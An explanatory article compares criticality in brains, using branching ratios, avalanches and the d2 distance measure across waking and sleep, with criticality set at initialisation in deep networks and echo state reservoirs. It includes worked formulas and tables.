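# Criticality set by design in artificial networks and criticality regulated by state in brains

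## What criticality is and what it means to be near it or far from it

A system is critical when it is at the boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour, where disturbances neither die out quickly nor grow. In a network, activity soon fades on one side of this boundary and spreads or becomes chaotic on the other. The idea comes from the physics of materials, and researchers now apply it to living and artificial neural networks. Engineers often place an artificial network near the boundary once, before training, by choosing how widely its random starting weights vary. A brain has no such single setting. Its distance from the boundary differs between waking, sleep and anaesthesia, and some neuroscientists think this helps explain why a person is conscious in some of these states and not others.

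Wilting and Priesemann (2019), in *25 years of criticality in neuroscience*, trace the study of criticality in neurons back to a 1994 proposal by Dunkelmann and Radons that neural networks organise themselves towards a critical state. Recordings that Beggs and Plenz published in 2003 set off thousands of further studies, and the results still conflict.

### Phase transitions and control parameters

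The standard first example of criticality is a magnet. The atoms in a piece of iron act like tiny compass needles. Above a certain temperature, heat jostles the needles so strongly that they point in every direction and cancel out. As the iron cools below that temperature, they increasingly line up, and the whole piece becomes magnetic. Physicists call such a change in collective behaviour a phase transition. Temperature is the control parameter, which determines which side of the boundary the system is on. Magnetisation is the order parameter, which is zero on one side of the boundary and rises from zero on the other. Because it rises without a jump, the boundary is a critical point. Muñoz (2018), in *Colloquium*, a review of criticality in living systems, stresses that at this point the alignments of atoms are correlated across the whole material, so a small push can have effects everywhere.

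In a network of neurons, the strength with which the neurons excite one another can play the part of temperature.

### One spike and what follows from it

Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. In *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular*, Wilting and Priesemann (2019) model the spread of spikes as a branching process. Time is divided into steps of 4 milliseconds, roughly the time a spike takes to pass from one neuron to the next. Each spike triggers a random number of spikes in the next step, and the average of that number is the branching ratio, m. Some spikes also arrive from outside, for instance from the sense organs. If A is the number of spikes in one step and h is the number that arrive from outside, the next step has mA + h spikes on average.

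A single extra spike causes, on average, m further spikes one step later, m² two steps later, and mᵏ k steps later. If m is below 1, these numbers shrink towards zero and the network is subcritical. If m is above 1, they grow and the network is supercritical. The network is critical when m is exactly 1.

A cascade contains 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1−m) spikes on average, counting the spike that began it. This is also the network's sensitivity to input, because one additional outside spike in every step eventually raises activity by 1/(1−m) spikes per step. The effect of a single extra spike falls to about 37% of its starting size after a time of −4 ms/ln m, called the time constant.

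| Branching ratio m | Sensitivity to input | Time constant | Effect left after 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 38 ms | 7% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 198 ms | 60% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 398 ms | 78% |

Raising m from 0.98 to 0.99 strengthens the coupling between neurons by about one percent but doubles both the sensitivity and the time constant. Further from 1, an equally small step has very little effect. *Operating in a Reverberating Regime Enables Rapid Tuning of Network States* (Wilting, Dehning and colleagues, 2018) compares two increases of 0.05. Sensitivity rises by 11% when m goes from 0.5 to 0.55, and sixfold when m goes from 0.94 to 0.99. This close to 1, even rounding m noticeably changes the time constant. For a recording from the visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat, Wilting and Priesemann give m as 0.98 and the time constant as 188 ms. An m of exactly 0.98 would give 198 ms, and 188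 ms corresponds to an m of about 0.979.

At m = 1 the formulas give infinity because the average number of spikes descended from the first one at each step stays at one forever. Almost every cascade stops after a few steps, but rare, enormous ones keep the average up. Neuroscientists call these cascades avalanches, and at the critical point of a branching process their sizes follow a power law: the probability of an avalanche of size S falls in proportion to S to the power −3/2. An avalanche ten times larger is about 32 times rarer, whether the comparison is between 10 and 100 spikes or between 10,000 and 100,000, so avalanches have no typical size. A power law alone does not establish criticality, since, as Muñoz points out, a plain random walk also yields one. Above m = 1 an avalanche has some chance of never ending, and that chance is the order parameter of this transition, the counterpart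 of magnetisation in the iron. In real networks, activity eventually levels off because too few resting neurons remain to excite.

### How near is near

No brain can be strictly critical, because the infinities above require an infinitely large network with no outside input. Muñoz notes that in a finite system they become peaks, so sensitivity has a maximum but remains finite. The useful quantity is therefore distance to criticality, meaning how far a system's dynamics are from those of the nearest critical system by some stated measure. In the branching process the obvious measure is 1−m. Other measures include d2, an estimate from a single recording that later sections discuss. *How critical is brain criticality?* (2022) proposes the distance as a metric for cognitive states and mental illness.

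Whether m = 0.98 counts as near-critical depends on the measure. The coupling strength is only two percent below the critical value, but the network behaves very differently from one at m = 0.9999, the value Wilting and Priesemann use for a nearly critical network. At m = 0.98 the sensitivity is 50 and the time constant is 0.2 seconds, compared with 10,000 and 40 seconds at m = 0.9999. They conclude that the cortex, with a typical m of 0.98 in their recordings, occupies its own regime, which they call reverberating. They also grant that they cannot rule out that the cortex is as close to the critical point as a finite network with constant input can be. Both interpretations fit the same numbers, so "near-critical" is a rather uninformative description unless a measure is given.

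No one can set m directly in a living brain because it reflects the combined effect of many things, including the strength of synapses (the contacts between neurons), the excitability of the cells and the amount of inhibition. According to a 2026 paper, *Does the brain's E:I balance really shape long-range temporal correlations?*, the most popular candidate for the brain's control parameter is the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory activity.

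### Two boundaries under one name

The branching process describes whether activity dies out or spreads. The edge of chaos is a different boundary, between ordered and chaotic dynamics. If the same network runs twice from slightly different starting states, the two runs converge when the dynamics are ordered and drift apart when they are chaotic. Mathematicians locate the edge with the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a tiny difference grows, which is negative in the ordered case, positive in the chaotic case and zero at the edge.

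The boundary between subcritical and supercritical avalanches coincides with the boundary between order and chaos in some simple models, but it need not. Kanders and Stoop (2016), in *Is cortical criticality unique?*, tested this with 128 simulated neurons, each with realistic spiking dynamics. They scaled up all the connections together, which moved the network from subcritical avalanches through critical to supercritical ones. If the boundaries coincided, the largest Lyapunov exponent should have gone from negative through zero to positive. It was positive throughout, at 17.8 per second in the subcritical and critical networks and 16.4 per second in the supercritical one.

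Kanders and Stoop traced the chaos to individual cells, above all to one neuron that they had set to fire spontaneously and that was chaotic even in isolation. This source could be considered unusual, but real neurons have internal dynamics too, unlike the units in the models where the boundaries coincided. A follow-up by Kanders, Lorimer and colleagues (2017), *Robust transformations of firing patterns for neural networks*, varied both the wiring and the neurons across ensembles of networks. It again found a single critical point for avalanches and no edge of chaos there.

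Coincidence remains possible. The researchers behind *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021), who report that many regions of the mouse brain operate near the edge of instability, argue that a network can in principle sit at both boundaries together. What the simulations rule out is inferring one from the other. This affects any comparison between brains and machines, because the usual recipes for artificial networks concern whether differences between inputs shrink or grow on their way through the network, while m in the cortex concerns whether activity dies or spreads. Two systems may both be "near criticality" and be near different things. (Some studies of brains concern yet another boundary, the one at which neurons begin to oscillate together.)

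### What a network gains and loses near the boundary

The table shows the gain in sensitivity. The longer time constant is also useful, because a network in which input lingers for 400 ms can combine a sound with one that came a third of a second earlier. Wilting and Priesemann list other quantities that peak at criticality in models, including the number of distinct activity patterns into which a network can temporarily settle and the range of input strengths over which its responses differ.

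The ear is the clearest biological example of that last benefit. Its receptors, the hair cells, work very close to the point at which they would begin to oscillate on their own. Muñoz shows that a cell exactly at this point responds in proportion to the cube root of the input, so a millionfold range of sound amplitudes produces a hundredfold range of responses, with the faintest sounds amplified most. The evidence for cognition in general is less direct. In *Critical dynamics predicts cognitive performance and provides a common framework*, Müller, Miron and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity from inside the skulls of people with epilepsy over several days and found that those whose activity was closer to critical did better on cognitive tests in several domains. This is a correlation in a clinical group, but it is in the direction the models predict.

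The disadvantages also grow near the critical point. A network that amplifies a faint signal also amplifies noise, so its response to the same stimulus varies more from trial to trial, and at the critical point this variability diverges. The network also recovers more slowly, an effect physicists call critical slowing down. The lingering activity that helps it combine two sounds also keeps it responding to the old one when something new arrives.

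Synapses change constantly, so a network too close to m = 1 could drift past it into runaway activity, which neuroscientists associate with epileptic seizures. Wilting and colleagues estimate the margin that a cortical network needs. The strength of a single synapse varies by about 50% over hours and days. If these fluctuations are largely independent, they mostly average out in a neuron with 10,000 outgoing synapses, and the number of spikes it triggers varies by 0.5/√10,000, or 0.5%. A margin of three standard deviations is then 1.5%, close to the distance from m = 1 that they measured.

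They also write the trade-off as a formula that subtracts a weighted penalty from a benefit, where both grow as m approaches 1. As a made-up example, let the benefit be 1/(1−m), the penalty the square of the benefit, and the weight 0.01. The net score is 9 at m = 0.9, peaks at 25 at m = 0.98 and falls to 0 at m = 0.99. Doubling the weight, as one might for a task in which reliability matters more than detecting faint signals, moves the best m to 0.96. The penalty must grow faster than the benefit near the critical point; otherwise the critical point itself would be best. If it does, the best distance from criticality is greater than zero and differs from task to task, so a network that faces several tasks would benefit from changing its distance.

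### Displacement, regulation and two claims about consciousness

A system's distance to criticality can change through displacement or regulation. Displacement is imposed from outside, for example by a drug or an experimenter, while regulation is produced by the system's own feedback. In *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, engineers moved a network between critical and subcritical activity by changing the strength of its input. This was displacement, even though the network's own synaptic updates carried out the move.

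The textbook case of regulation is a sandpile. Grains fall on it slowly and steepen it until avalanches carry sand off the edge and make it less steep. This feedback brings the slope, which is the control parameter, near its critical value without outside adjustment. Hair cells have a similar feedback that acts on their calcium ion concentration.

Feedback can also hold a system at other distances from the critical point. *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* sets out the hypothesis that criticality is the single target around which a healthy brain tunes itself. Wilting and colleagues propose instead that cortical circuits stay subcritical and change their distance from the critical point to suit the task. These changes happen over a few hundred milliseconds through neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how strongly neurons respond) and over hours through slower changes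 in synapses. Their proposal is about computation and makes no claim about consciousness.

Claims about consciousness that appeal to criticality usually concern global states of consciousness, such as wakefulness, dreaming, dreamless sleep or anaesthesia, rather than the content of an experience, such as seeing red. The position claim is that a system is conscious when, or because, it is near criticality. Algom and Shriki (2026), in *Critical brain dynamics as a unifying mechanistic framework for theories of consciousness*, defend a careful version, on which "a system capable of conscious experience" is more likely to be conscious near criticality and to lose consciousness as it moves away. Without the restriction to systems capable of conscious experience, the claim would also apply to a sandpile near criticality. Algom, Nachshoni and colleagues (2026), in *From structure to experience*,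 go further. Drawing on Spinoza, they identify conscious experience with brain activity near criticality, as one reality under two descriptions.

The capacity claim is that consciousness depends on a system's ability to change its distance to criticality, so that a system without this ability cannot be conscious. A network that an engineer fixes at m = 0.98 is as close to criticality as typical cortex, measured by 1−m, but it cannot change that distance.

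## How designers place an artificial network at a critical point

Designers usually put an artificial network at the edge of chaos by adjusting its initial random connection strengths, called weights. They do this in deep feedforward networks, where a signal passes once through many layers, to make training possible. In reservoirs, where neurons feed back into one another, they do it to make the effects of past input last.

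### How a signal travels through a deep network

Each neuron in a deep feedforward network multiplies the outputs of the N neurons in the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and adds its own constant, called the bias. It then applies a fixed activation function φ to the sum. One common choice is tanh, which is almost a straight line for sums near zero and flattens towards −1 and 1 for large negative and positive sums.

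The designer draws the weights and biases from normal distributions with mean zero. The weights have variance σw²/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer, and the biases have variance σb². Dividing by N keeps each neuron's summed input at the same scale regardless of layer size. The designer therefore has two control parameters to set, σw² and σb².

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated what such a network does to a signal when its layers are very wide. Let q be the average squared sum in a layer. Each sum adds many independent random numbers, so the sums follow a bell curve, and a typical one is √q z, where z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The neurons then put out φ(√q z). The average square of these outputs is E[φ(√q z)²], where E stands for the average over z. The weights multiply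 this by σw² and the biases add σb², so the next layer has

q(next) = σw² E[φ(√q z)²] + σb².

Only the variance of the weights matters, not their individual values. With tanh and some bias, q approaches the same fixed value, q*, whatever the size of the input, often within four layers.

### How a difference between two inputs travels

Now suppose that two inputs differ very slightly, like two photographs that differ in one pixel. At each neuron the two sums differ by a small amount. The activation function multiplies that amount by its slope at that point, φ′, and the next layer's weights mix the results together. The biases are the same for both inputs and cancel. On average, one layer therefore multiplies the squared difference by

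χ = σw² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

Differences shrink when χ is below 1, the ordered phase, and grow when χ is above 1, the chaotic phase. The network is critical when χ = 1. For tanh, the pairs of variances that meet this condition form a curve that starts at σw² = 1 with σb² = 0 and passes close to σw² = 1.95 with σb² = 0.09.

Each layer multiplies the squared difference between two inputs by χ, much as each time step multiplies the expected number of spikes by the branching ratio m. After l layers the squared difference is χ^l times its original size. The network's depth scale, 1/|ln χ|, is the number of layers over which the squared difference shrinks or grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The depth scale is 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9, 49.5 layers at χ = 0.98, and infinite at χ = 1.

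Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used this to derive a limit on how deep a trainable network can be. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes when that weight changes. The training algorithm computes the gradients backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies the squared gradient by the same χ. In the ordered phase the gradients almost vanish before they reach the early layers, so those layers barely learn. In the chaotic phase the gradients explode. Measurements in random networks of 240 layers matched this prediction over many orders of magnitude.

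They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. Training succeeded up to a depth of about six depth scales, at which point a squared difference has fallen to about 1/400 of its original size. They left open why the limit is six. This rule allows about 57 layers for a network with χ = 0.9 and about 300 for one with χ = 0.98. The rule also applies in the chaotic phase, except that 1/|ln χ| describes only the gradients there. A separate average determines how many layers two inputs take to settle at a fixed degree of dissimilarity.

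Dropout is a training technique that silences a random share of the neurons at each step, so the same input gives a different signal each time. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that any amount of dropout removes the critical point. Silencing 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

### A worked case

The calculation is simplest for the ReLU, an activation function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Its slope is 0 for half the neurons on average and 1 for the other half, so the average squared slope is 1/2 whatever the value of q. This gives χ = σw²/2, so the critical weight variance is 2. Designers call this choice He initialisation, after Kaiming He, whose group introduced it in 2015.

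| Weight variance σw² | χ | Depth scale | Squared difference after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 9.5 layers | 0.005 of its original size |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | infinite | unchanged on average |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 10.5 layers | 117 times its original size |

Lowering the variance by 10% makes a 50-layer network almost insensitive to small differences between inputs, while raising it by 10% makes the network extremely sensitive to them. At σw² = 2 without biases, the signal size q also stays the same from layer to layer, because the ReLU halves the mean square and the weights double it again. Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* that adding biases makes q grow by σb² in every layer, so it never reaches a fixed value.

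The value 2 applies more widely than this derivation shows. In *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025) studied the largest factor by which a ReLU network can stretch a small change in its input. At σw² = 2, this factor grows only slowly with depth. They proved that the same is true of very wide networks with weakly correlated weights, or with some connections removed and the rest rescaled to compensate.

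### Why χ = 1 is not enough

The condition χ = 1 relates the two variances but doesn't determine which point on the critical line to choose. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) examined tanh networks at points on the line that differ in how many neurons are stuck on the flat parts of the tanh curve. It concluded that the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for the best training.

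Price and colleagues found that the critical condition itself causes the failure for one function, a shifted ReLU. Its output is zero until the sum passes a threshold, and they studied it because a network with many silent neurons needs less computation. For this function, the condition that keeps differences steady also makes the signal size q unstable. If chance pushes q slightly above q*, it grows exponentially through later layers. Capping the neurons' output prevented this, and fully connected networks with up to 85% of their neurons silent then trained to about the accuracy of ordinary ReLU networks.

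The position on the critical line also matters because only very small differences between inputs survive there almost unchanged. Let ε be the dissimilarity of two inputs, defined as 1 minus their correlation. On the critical line of a smooth function such as tanh, each layer changes ε to roughly ε − κε², where κ increases with q*. If κ = 0.0625, two pairs of inputs with dissimilarities of 1 and 0.1 have dissimilarities of about 0.33 and 0.083 after 32 layers, so the first pair is still four times as dissimilar as the second. After 1,000 layers the values are 0.016 and 0.014, and the network has almost erased the difference between the two pairs' dissimilarities. A larger q* lets the network compute more complicated functions, because its neurons use the curved part of tanh, but it also speeds up this erasure.

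### Networks of finite width

The formulas above assume infinitely wide layers. In a layer of finite width, the average over the neurons deviates slightly from its expected value, so the factor by which a difference grows varies randomly from layer to layer. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, models the logarithm of the squared difference as a random walk through the layers.

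He illustrates the effect with a network in which every layer multiplies the squared difference by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. Averaged over many such networks, the squared difference stays the same. But one step of each kind gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so in a typical network it shrinks by about 22% over 50 layers. A few networks that happen to draw many factors of 1.1 keep the average from falling, much as rare enormous avalanches do in a branching process at m = 1. A designer trains a single network, and so needs χ slightly above 1.

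For tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05, the critical σw² rises by about 8/N, which is 0.12 for layers of 64 neurons, where simulations gave 0.14, and less than 0.01 for layers of 1,000. The effect of ignoring this rise builds up with depth. On the infinite-width critical line, a tanh network 64 neurons wide shrinks squared differences and squared gradients by a factor of 14 over a hundred layers. The "unchanged on average" entry in the ReLU table also needs correcting for finite width. Caesar's formula implies that in a typical ReLU network of width 64, the squared difference falls to about 14% of its initial value over 50 layers, and that a σw² of 2.08 would keep it steady.

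Researchers had disagreed about whether the critical point moves. Calculations of averages over many networks found no shift of order 1/N, while simulations of single networks found the transition at a larger weight variance. Caesar attributes the disagreement to the two groups measuring different things. The point at which the average difference stays steady moves slightly towards smaller weights, but the shift appears only once the depth is comparable to the width.

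Caesar also offers a rule, Crinit, that sets the starting weights from the activation function, depth and width without a search. It first picks the largest q* at which a network of that depth still keeps enough information about how similar its inputs are. For tanh, this is 0.31 at 32 layers and 0.14 at 96. It then sets the two variances, including the finite-width shift, and finally scales the first layer separately so that the signal has the right size from the start. He tested Crinit on handwritten digits with tanh networks 64 neurons wide, without the architectural aids that modern networks use, and trained a hundred networks for each rule.

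| Rule for the starting weights | Accuracy, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default (σw² = 1/3) | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| LeCun (σw² = 1) | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| He (σw² = 2) | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Infinite-width critical line, at Crinit's q* | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |

The network in the first row is far from the edge. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so χ is at most 1/3 when σw² = 1/3. Over 32 layers the squared difference falls below 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size, and the network does no better than labelling every image as a 1. At 96 layers, the gap between the last two rows is smaller than its statistical error. Most of Crinit's advantage therefore comes from its choice of q* and its first layer, and the finite-width shift adds little to the accuracy. The tests covered only narrow networks and two small sets of images.

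Caesar's random walk also produces avalanches, if an avalanche is defined as a run of layers in which the difference stays above its starting value. Their sizes follow a power law with exponent 4/3, whereas the exponent for a critical branching process is 3/2. Power-law avalanches in an artificial network are therefore not evidence that it is at the same kind of boundary as a network of spiking neurons with m = 1.

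### The one point that works at any depth

Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) found in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* that, in very wide networks, the similarity between inputs survives to any depth at only one critical point. For tanh, this point is the end of the critical line, where σw² = 1 and there is no bias. This agrees with the erasure described above, because κ falls to zero there. Crinit follows the same logic, moving towards that end as the network gets deeper because its q* gets smaller.

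LeCun's rule also sets σw² = 1, yet it reached only 71.3% in Caesar's 96-layer networks. Combette and colleagues take the width to infinity before the depth, but Caesar's networks were deeper than they were wide, so random fluctuations accumulated. Combette and colleagues show that orthogonal weights, which are random rotations and preserve the length of every signal, largely remove these fluctuations. Caesar's tests support this, as orthogonal weights with σw² = 1 reached 94.3% at 96 layers.

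A network's initial weights also affect what it learns first. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another, and it determines which patterns the network learns quickly. At the critical point and at great depth, this kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs for the two examples. If the network makes all its inputs look alike, training can do little to tell them apart. The result assumes that the kernel stays constant during training, which holds for extremely wide networks whose weights barely move.

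### Reservoirs and the spectral radius

In a reservoir the same neurons process the input step after step, so what matters is how long an input's effect lasts, not how many layers it survives. The echo state network is a widely used kind. Its state x is a list of the activities of all N neurons, which at each time step becomes

x(t) = tanh(ρ W x(t−1) + ω W_in u(t)),

where u is the input, W holds the random weights among the neurons, W_in holds the random weights from the input, and ρ and ω are numbers that the designer chooses. Ceni and Gallicchio (2023), in *Edge of Stability Echo State Network*, describe how training leaves W and W_in untouched. It adjusts only the readout, a set of weights that combines the activities into an output.

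The control parameter is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix. To set it, the designer draws a random matrix, computes its spectral radius and multiplies every weight by the ratio of the desired radius to the computed one. For a reservoir of 400 neurons with weights of variance 1, the radius is about √400 = 20, so the designer multiplies each weight by 0.0475 to reach a target of 0.95. If the weights have variance 1/N, where N is the number of neurons, the radius is already close to 1, and multiplying the weights by ρ gives a spectral radius of about ρ.

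For weak signals tanh is nearly a straight line, so *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) writes the state as a sum of all past inputs, with the input from k steps ago multiplied by the matrix k times. That input's effect eventually shrinks as ρ^k. It falls to 37% in 1.4 steps with ρ = 0.5, in about 19 with ρ = 0.95, and in about 99 with ρ = 0.99. Designers who want a long memory therefore choose a spectral radius ρ just below 1.

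### What the echo state property requires

A reservoir is useful only if its state depends on the input and not on the arbitrary state it started in. This is the echo state property. *Ensemble Reservoir Computing for Dynamical Systems* (2023) defines it as the condition that the infinite history of inputs uniquely determines the current state. Two copies of the reservoir that receive the same input must therefore converge, whatever their starting states.

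A reservoir with a spectral radius above 1 can lack the echo state property without input and have it with input. One example is a single tanh neuron whose weight to itself, and therefore spectral radius, is 1.5. Without input, it settles at 0.86 if it starts above zero and at −0.86 if it starts below, so the effect of its starting state never fades and the property fails. With a constant input of 2, two copies that start at −1 and 1 agree to three decimal places after three steps, because the input pushes the neuron onto the flat part of tanh, where differences shrink.

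*Chasing the Echo State Property* (2018) explains that the familiar condition, a radius below 1, comes from studying small activity around the silent state of a reservoir without input, and that with real input it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The single neuron above shows that it is not necessary. It is not sufficient because the slopes of tanh differ between neurons and change at every step, so the reservoir in effect applies a different matrix each time. A sequence of different matrices can amplify a difference even if each matrix, applied repeatedly on its own, would shrink it to zero. According to *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cellular Automata and Heterogeneous Topology Networks* (2024), Herbert Jaeger, who introduced echo state networks, warned against treating a radius below 1 as a guarantee.

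The echo state property is guaranteed for every input if the largest singular value of ρW, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any pattern in one step, is below 1. In a large random matrix with independent weights, this value is about twice the spectral radius, so the guarantee requires a radius below about 0.5, at which an input's effect fades almost at once. Basterrech (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of the Echo State Property*, tested reservoirs between this strict condition and the looser one, a spectral radius below 1. His results suggest that the actual limit lies closer to the strict condition, so a designer who sets the radius to 0.95 and checks nothing else is taking some risk.

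Designers set the radius near 1 as a rule of thumb and adjust it together with the input strength ω. Ceni and Gallicchio think this still leaves reservoirs too stable, because input pushes the neurons onto the flat parts of tanh. Their alternative mixes the usual update with a rotation of the previous state, which neither stretches nor shrinks it. The designer sets one number in advance to control the mixture, and this determines how close the network runs to the edge of chaos. In their experiments, this design reached the theoretical maximum of short-term memory.

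### What the choice fixes and what it leaves open

In a deep network, a person or a software default sets σw² and σb² before the network processes any data. This choice determines whether signals and gradients pass through the network at the start of training. It does not determine how close the trained network is to criticality, because the formula for χ assumes independent random weights, and training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data. *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021) reports that various feedforward networks perform best at the edge of chaos, but it describes how training brings them there as an open question. The term "critically initialised" therefore describes a network only before training, and its distance from criticality after training has to be measured separately.

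Many modern architectures also make the exact variance less important. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving the signal a direct path through the network. Normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. In *ReZero is All You Need*, Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020) multiplied each layer's own contribution by a trainable number that starts at zero. Before training, every layer therefore passes its input on unchanged, and differences between inputs neither grow nor shrink, whatever the weights are. With this change, they trained fully connected networks of up to 10,000 layers to fit their training data on a laptop. Residual connections alone did not bring this benefit, and a 32-layer network without normalisation learned more slowly with them than without them. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models,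 combined residual connections with normalisation from the beginning.

Unlike a deep network's weights, a reservoir's recurrent weights never change, so a spectral radius of 0.95 stays at 0.95. The reservoir's distance from the edge of chaos can still change, because stronger input flattens the neurons' response and makes the dynamics more stable. This change is displacement because it comes from outside the network. Researchers have built artificial networks that adjust themselves while they run, but the standard recipes don't use the network's activity to adjust σw² or ρ.

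## How close the cortex is to criticality in waking and in sleep

Designers of artificial networks choose the weight variance or spectral radius, but neuroscientists have to use recordings of a living cortex, often from a few dozen neurons out of many millions, to infer how close it is to criticality. They use several methods, and the results conflict even on whether the cortex is closer to criticality in waking or in sleep. In recent measurements in rats and mice, it was closest in waking, while in an earlier set of human recordings it was closest in deep sleep.

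Mammals have two kinds of sleep, REM (rapid eye movement) and NREM (non-REM). In REM sleep, the electrical activity of the cortex looks much like that of waking, and people woken from it usually report dreams. Researchers divide human NREM sleep into stages N1 to N3, from lightest to deepest. In N3, also called slow-wave sleep, large groups of neurons repeatedly fire together and then fall silent together.

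### From a recording to a distance

Sooter, Fontenele and colleagues (2026) introduce a measure called d2 in *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series*. It needs only one time series, such as the number of spikes a group of neurons fires in each successive 40-millisecond interval.

They begin by fitting an autoregressive model, which predicts each value of the series from the values just before it:

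x(t) = φ₁x(t−1) + φ₂x(t−2) + … + φₙx(t−n) + noise.

Here x is the deviation of the activity from its average, the φs are fixed weights, and n is the number of past values, or lags, that the model uses. Fitting sets the weights so that the model's activity correlates with itself at every lag from 1 to n exactly as strongly as the recorded activity does. Of all the models that meet this condition, this one adds the fewest assumptions. It also needs little data, so the researchers can fit it to one minute of recording at a time.

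They then use the renormalization group, a technique from the physics of phase transitions, to work out which autoregressive models are critical. It repeatedly removes the fastest fluctuations from a series and rescales what is left. If activity is correlated with its past for only two seconds, removing everything faster than several seconds leaves pure noise, in which successive values are unrelated. A critical series never becomes pure noise, because its values stay correlated at every timescale. *Emergent critical oscillations in motor cortex of Parkinson's patients*, which uses the same theory, adds that a critical model must also lie at a boundary between different kinds of behaviour. Like a critical series, pure noise looks the same at every scale, but it is not at a boundary, since nearby models also turn into noise when the fast fluctuations are removed. By these criteria, an autoregressive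 model is critical when its weights add up to 1.

The last step is to measure how far the fitted model is from the nearest critical one. Suppose that the fitted model really did produce the data, and that an observer watches the series to decide between it and a critical model. Each new value adds a little evidence, on average in favour of the fitted model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence rate is the average amount of evidence per step in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. The value of d2 is this rate for the critical model that is hardest to tell apart from the fitted one, so a d2 of 0 means that no amount of data would separate them. (The 2 marks the least demanding type of criticality that these models can have. The distances to more demanding types, d4, d6 and so on, are never smaller.)

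An advantage of this definition is that it compares what two models do and ignores how anyone chose to write down their parameters.

### The one-lag case

The calculation below applies the definition to the simplest autoregressive model. It does not come from the article by Sooter and colleagues.

Let x(t) = φx(t−1) + noise, where φ is between 0 and 1 and the noise has variance σ². A model of this form is critical only when φ = 1, which makes it a random walk. The random walk's noise variance, s², can take any value.

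If the last value was x, the fitted model predicts φx for the next one and the random walk predicts x, so the predictions differ by (1−φ)x. The variance of x is σ²/(1−φ²), which makes the average squared difference between the predictions σ²(1−φ)/(1+φ). The random walk also misses the noise itself, so its average squared error is

σ² + σ²(1−φ)/(1+φ) = 2σ²/(1+φ).

When both models have bell-shaped noise, the divergence rate in bits is

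½ log₂(s²/σ²) + [(random walk's average squared error)/s² − 1]/(2 ln 2).

The random walk that is hardest to tell apart from the fitted model has s² equal to its own average squared error, 2σ²/(1+φ). The second term is then zero, which leaves

d2 = ½ log₂(2/(1+φ)).

| φ | d2, bits per step | Steps per bit of evidence | Time per bit, at 40 ms a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 s |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 4.8 | 0.19 s |
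| 0.9 | 0.037 | 27 | 1.1 s |
| 0.99 | 0.0036 | 277 | 11 s |

Near φ = 1 the formula is roughly 0.36(1−φ), so halving the remaining gap halves d2.

The noise variance cancels out, which is useful because noise can distort other measures. Researchers often look for a nearby critical point by checking whether a signal's variance grows and its fluctuations slow down. Harris, Gollo and Fulcher (2023), in *Tracking the distance to criticality in systems with unknown noise*, point out that the theory behind these signs comes largely from simple, exactly solvable systems. In the one-lag model, doubling the noise variance doubles the variance of x but leaves φ unchanged, so someone judging by variance alone would wrongly conclude that the system had moved towards its critical point.

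The value of d2 depends on the settings of the analysis. Keeping only every second value of a series with φ = 0.99 lowers φ to 0.98 and doubles d2 per step. The number of lags matters even more. A calculation like the one above gives pure noise a d2 of ½ log₂(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of lags. This is 0.5 with one lag but only 0.07 with ten, because a critical model with ten lags can spread its weights across them and come close to noise. Values of d2 from different laboratories can therefore be compared only if the step length and the number of lags match.

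A random walk has a d2 of zero. A low d2 means that activity drifts for a long time before returning to its average, as it would in a network near a critical point. Anything else that caused such drift would also lower d2.

### Waking and sleeping rats and mice

Sooter and colleagues applied d2 to spikes from the primary visual cortex of rats and mice. They had 96 to 240 hours of recordings from each of eight rats, with about 35 neurons at a time. The 13 mouse recordings lasted about six hours each and covered about 67 neurons. The animals moved and slept freely. The laboratories that made the recordings had already classified the time as waking, NREM sleep or REM sleep, using the animals' movements and the local field potential, the summed electrical signal of the tissue around an electrode.

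In both species, d2 was smallest in waking, larger in REM sleep and largest in NREM sleep. Consistent with this, avalanche sizes in the same data followed a power law over the widest range in waking. In the waking mice, the exponent for avalanche size was 1.50, the value for a critical branching process. The exponent for avalanche duration was 1.56, whereas a critical branching process gives 2 and a random walk gives 1.5. The waking cortex was thus closest to critical as measured by d2, which is not quite the same as having a branching ratio close to 1.

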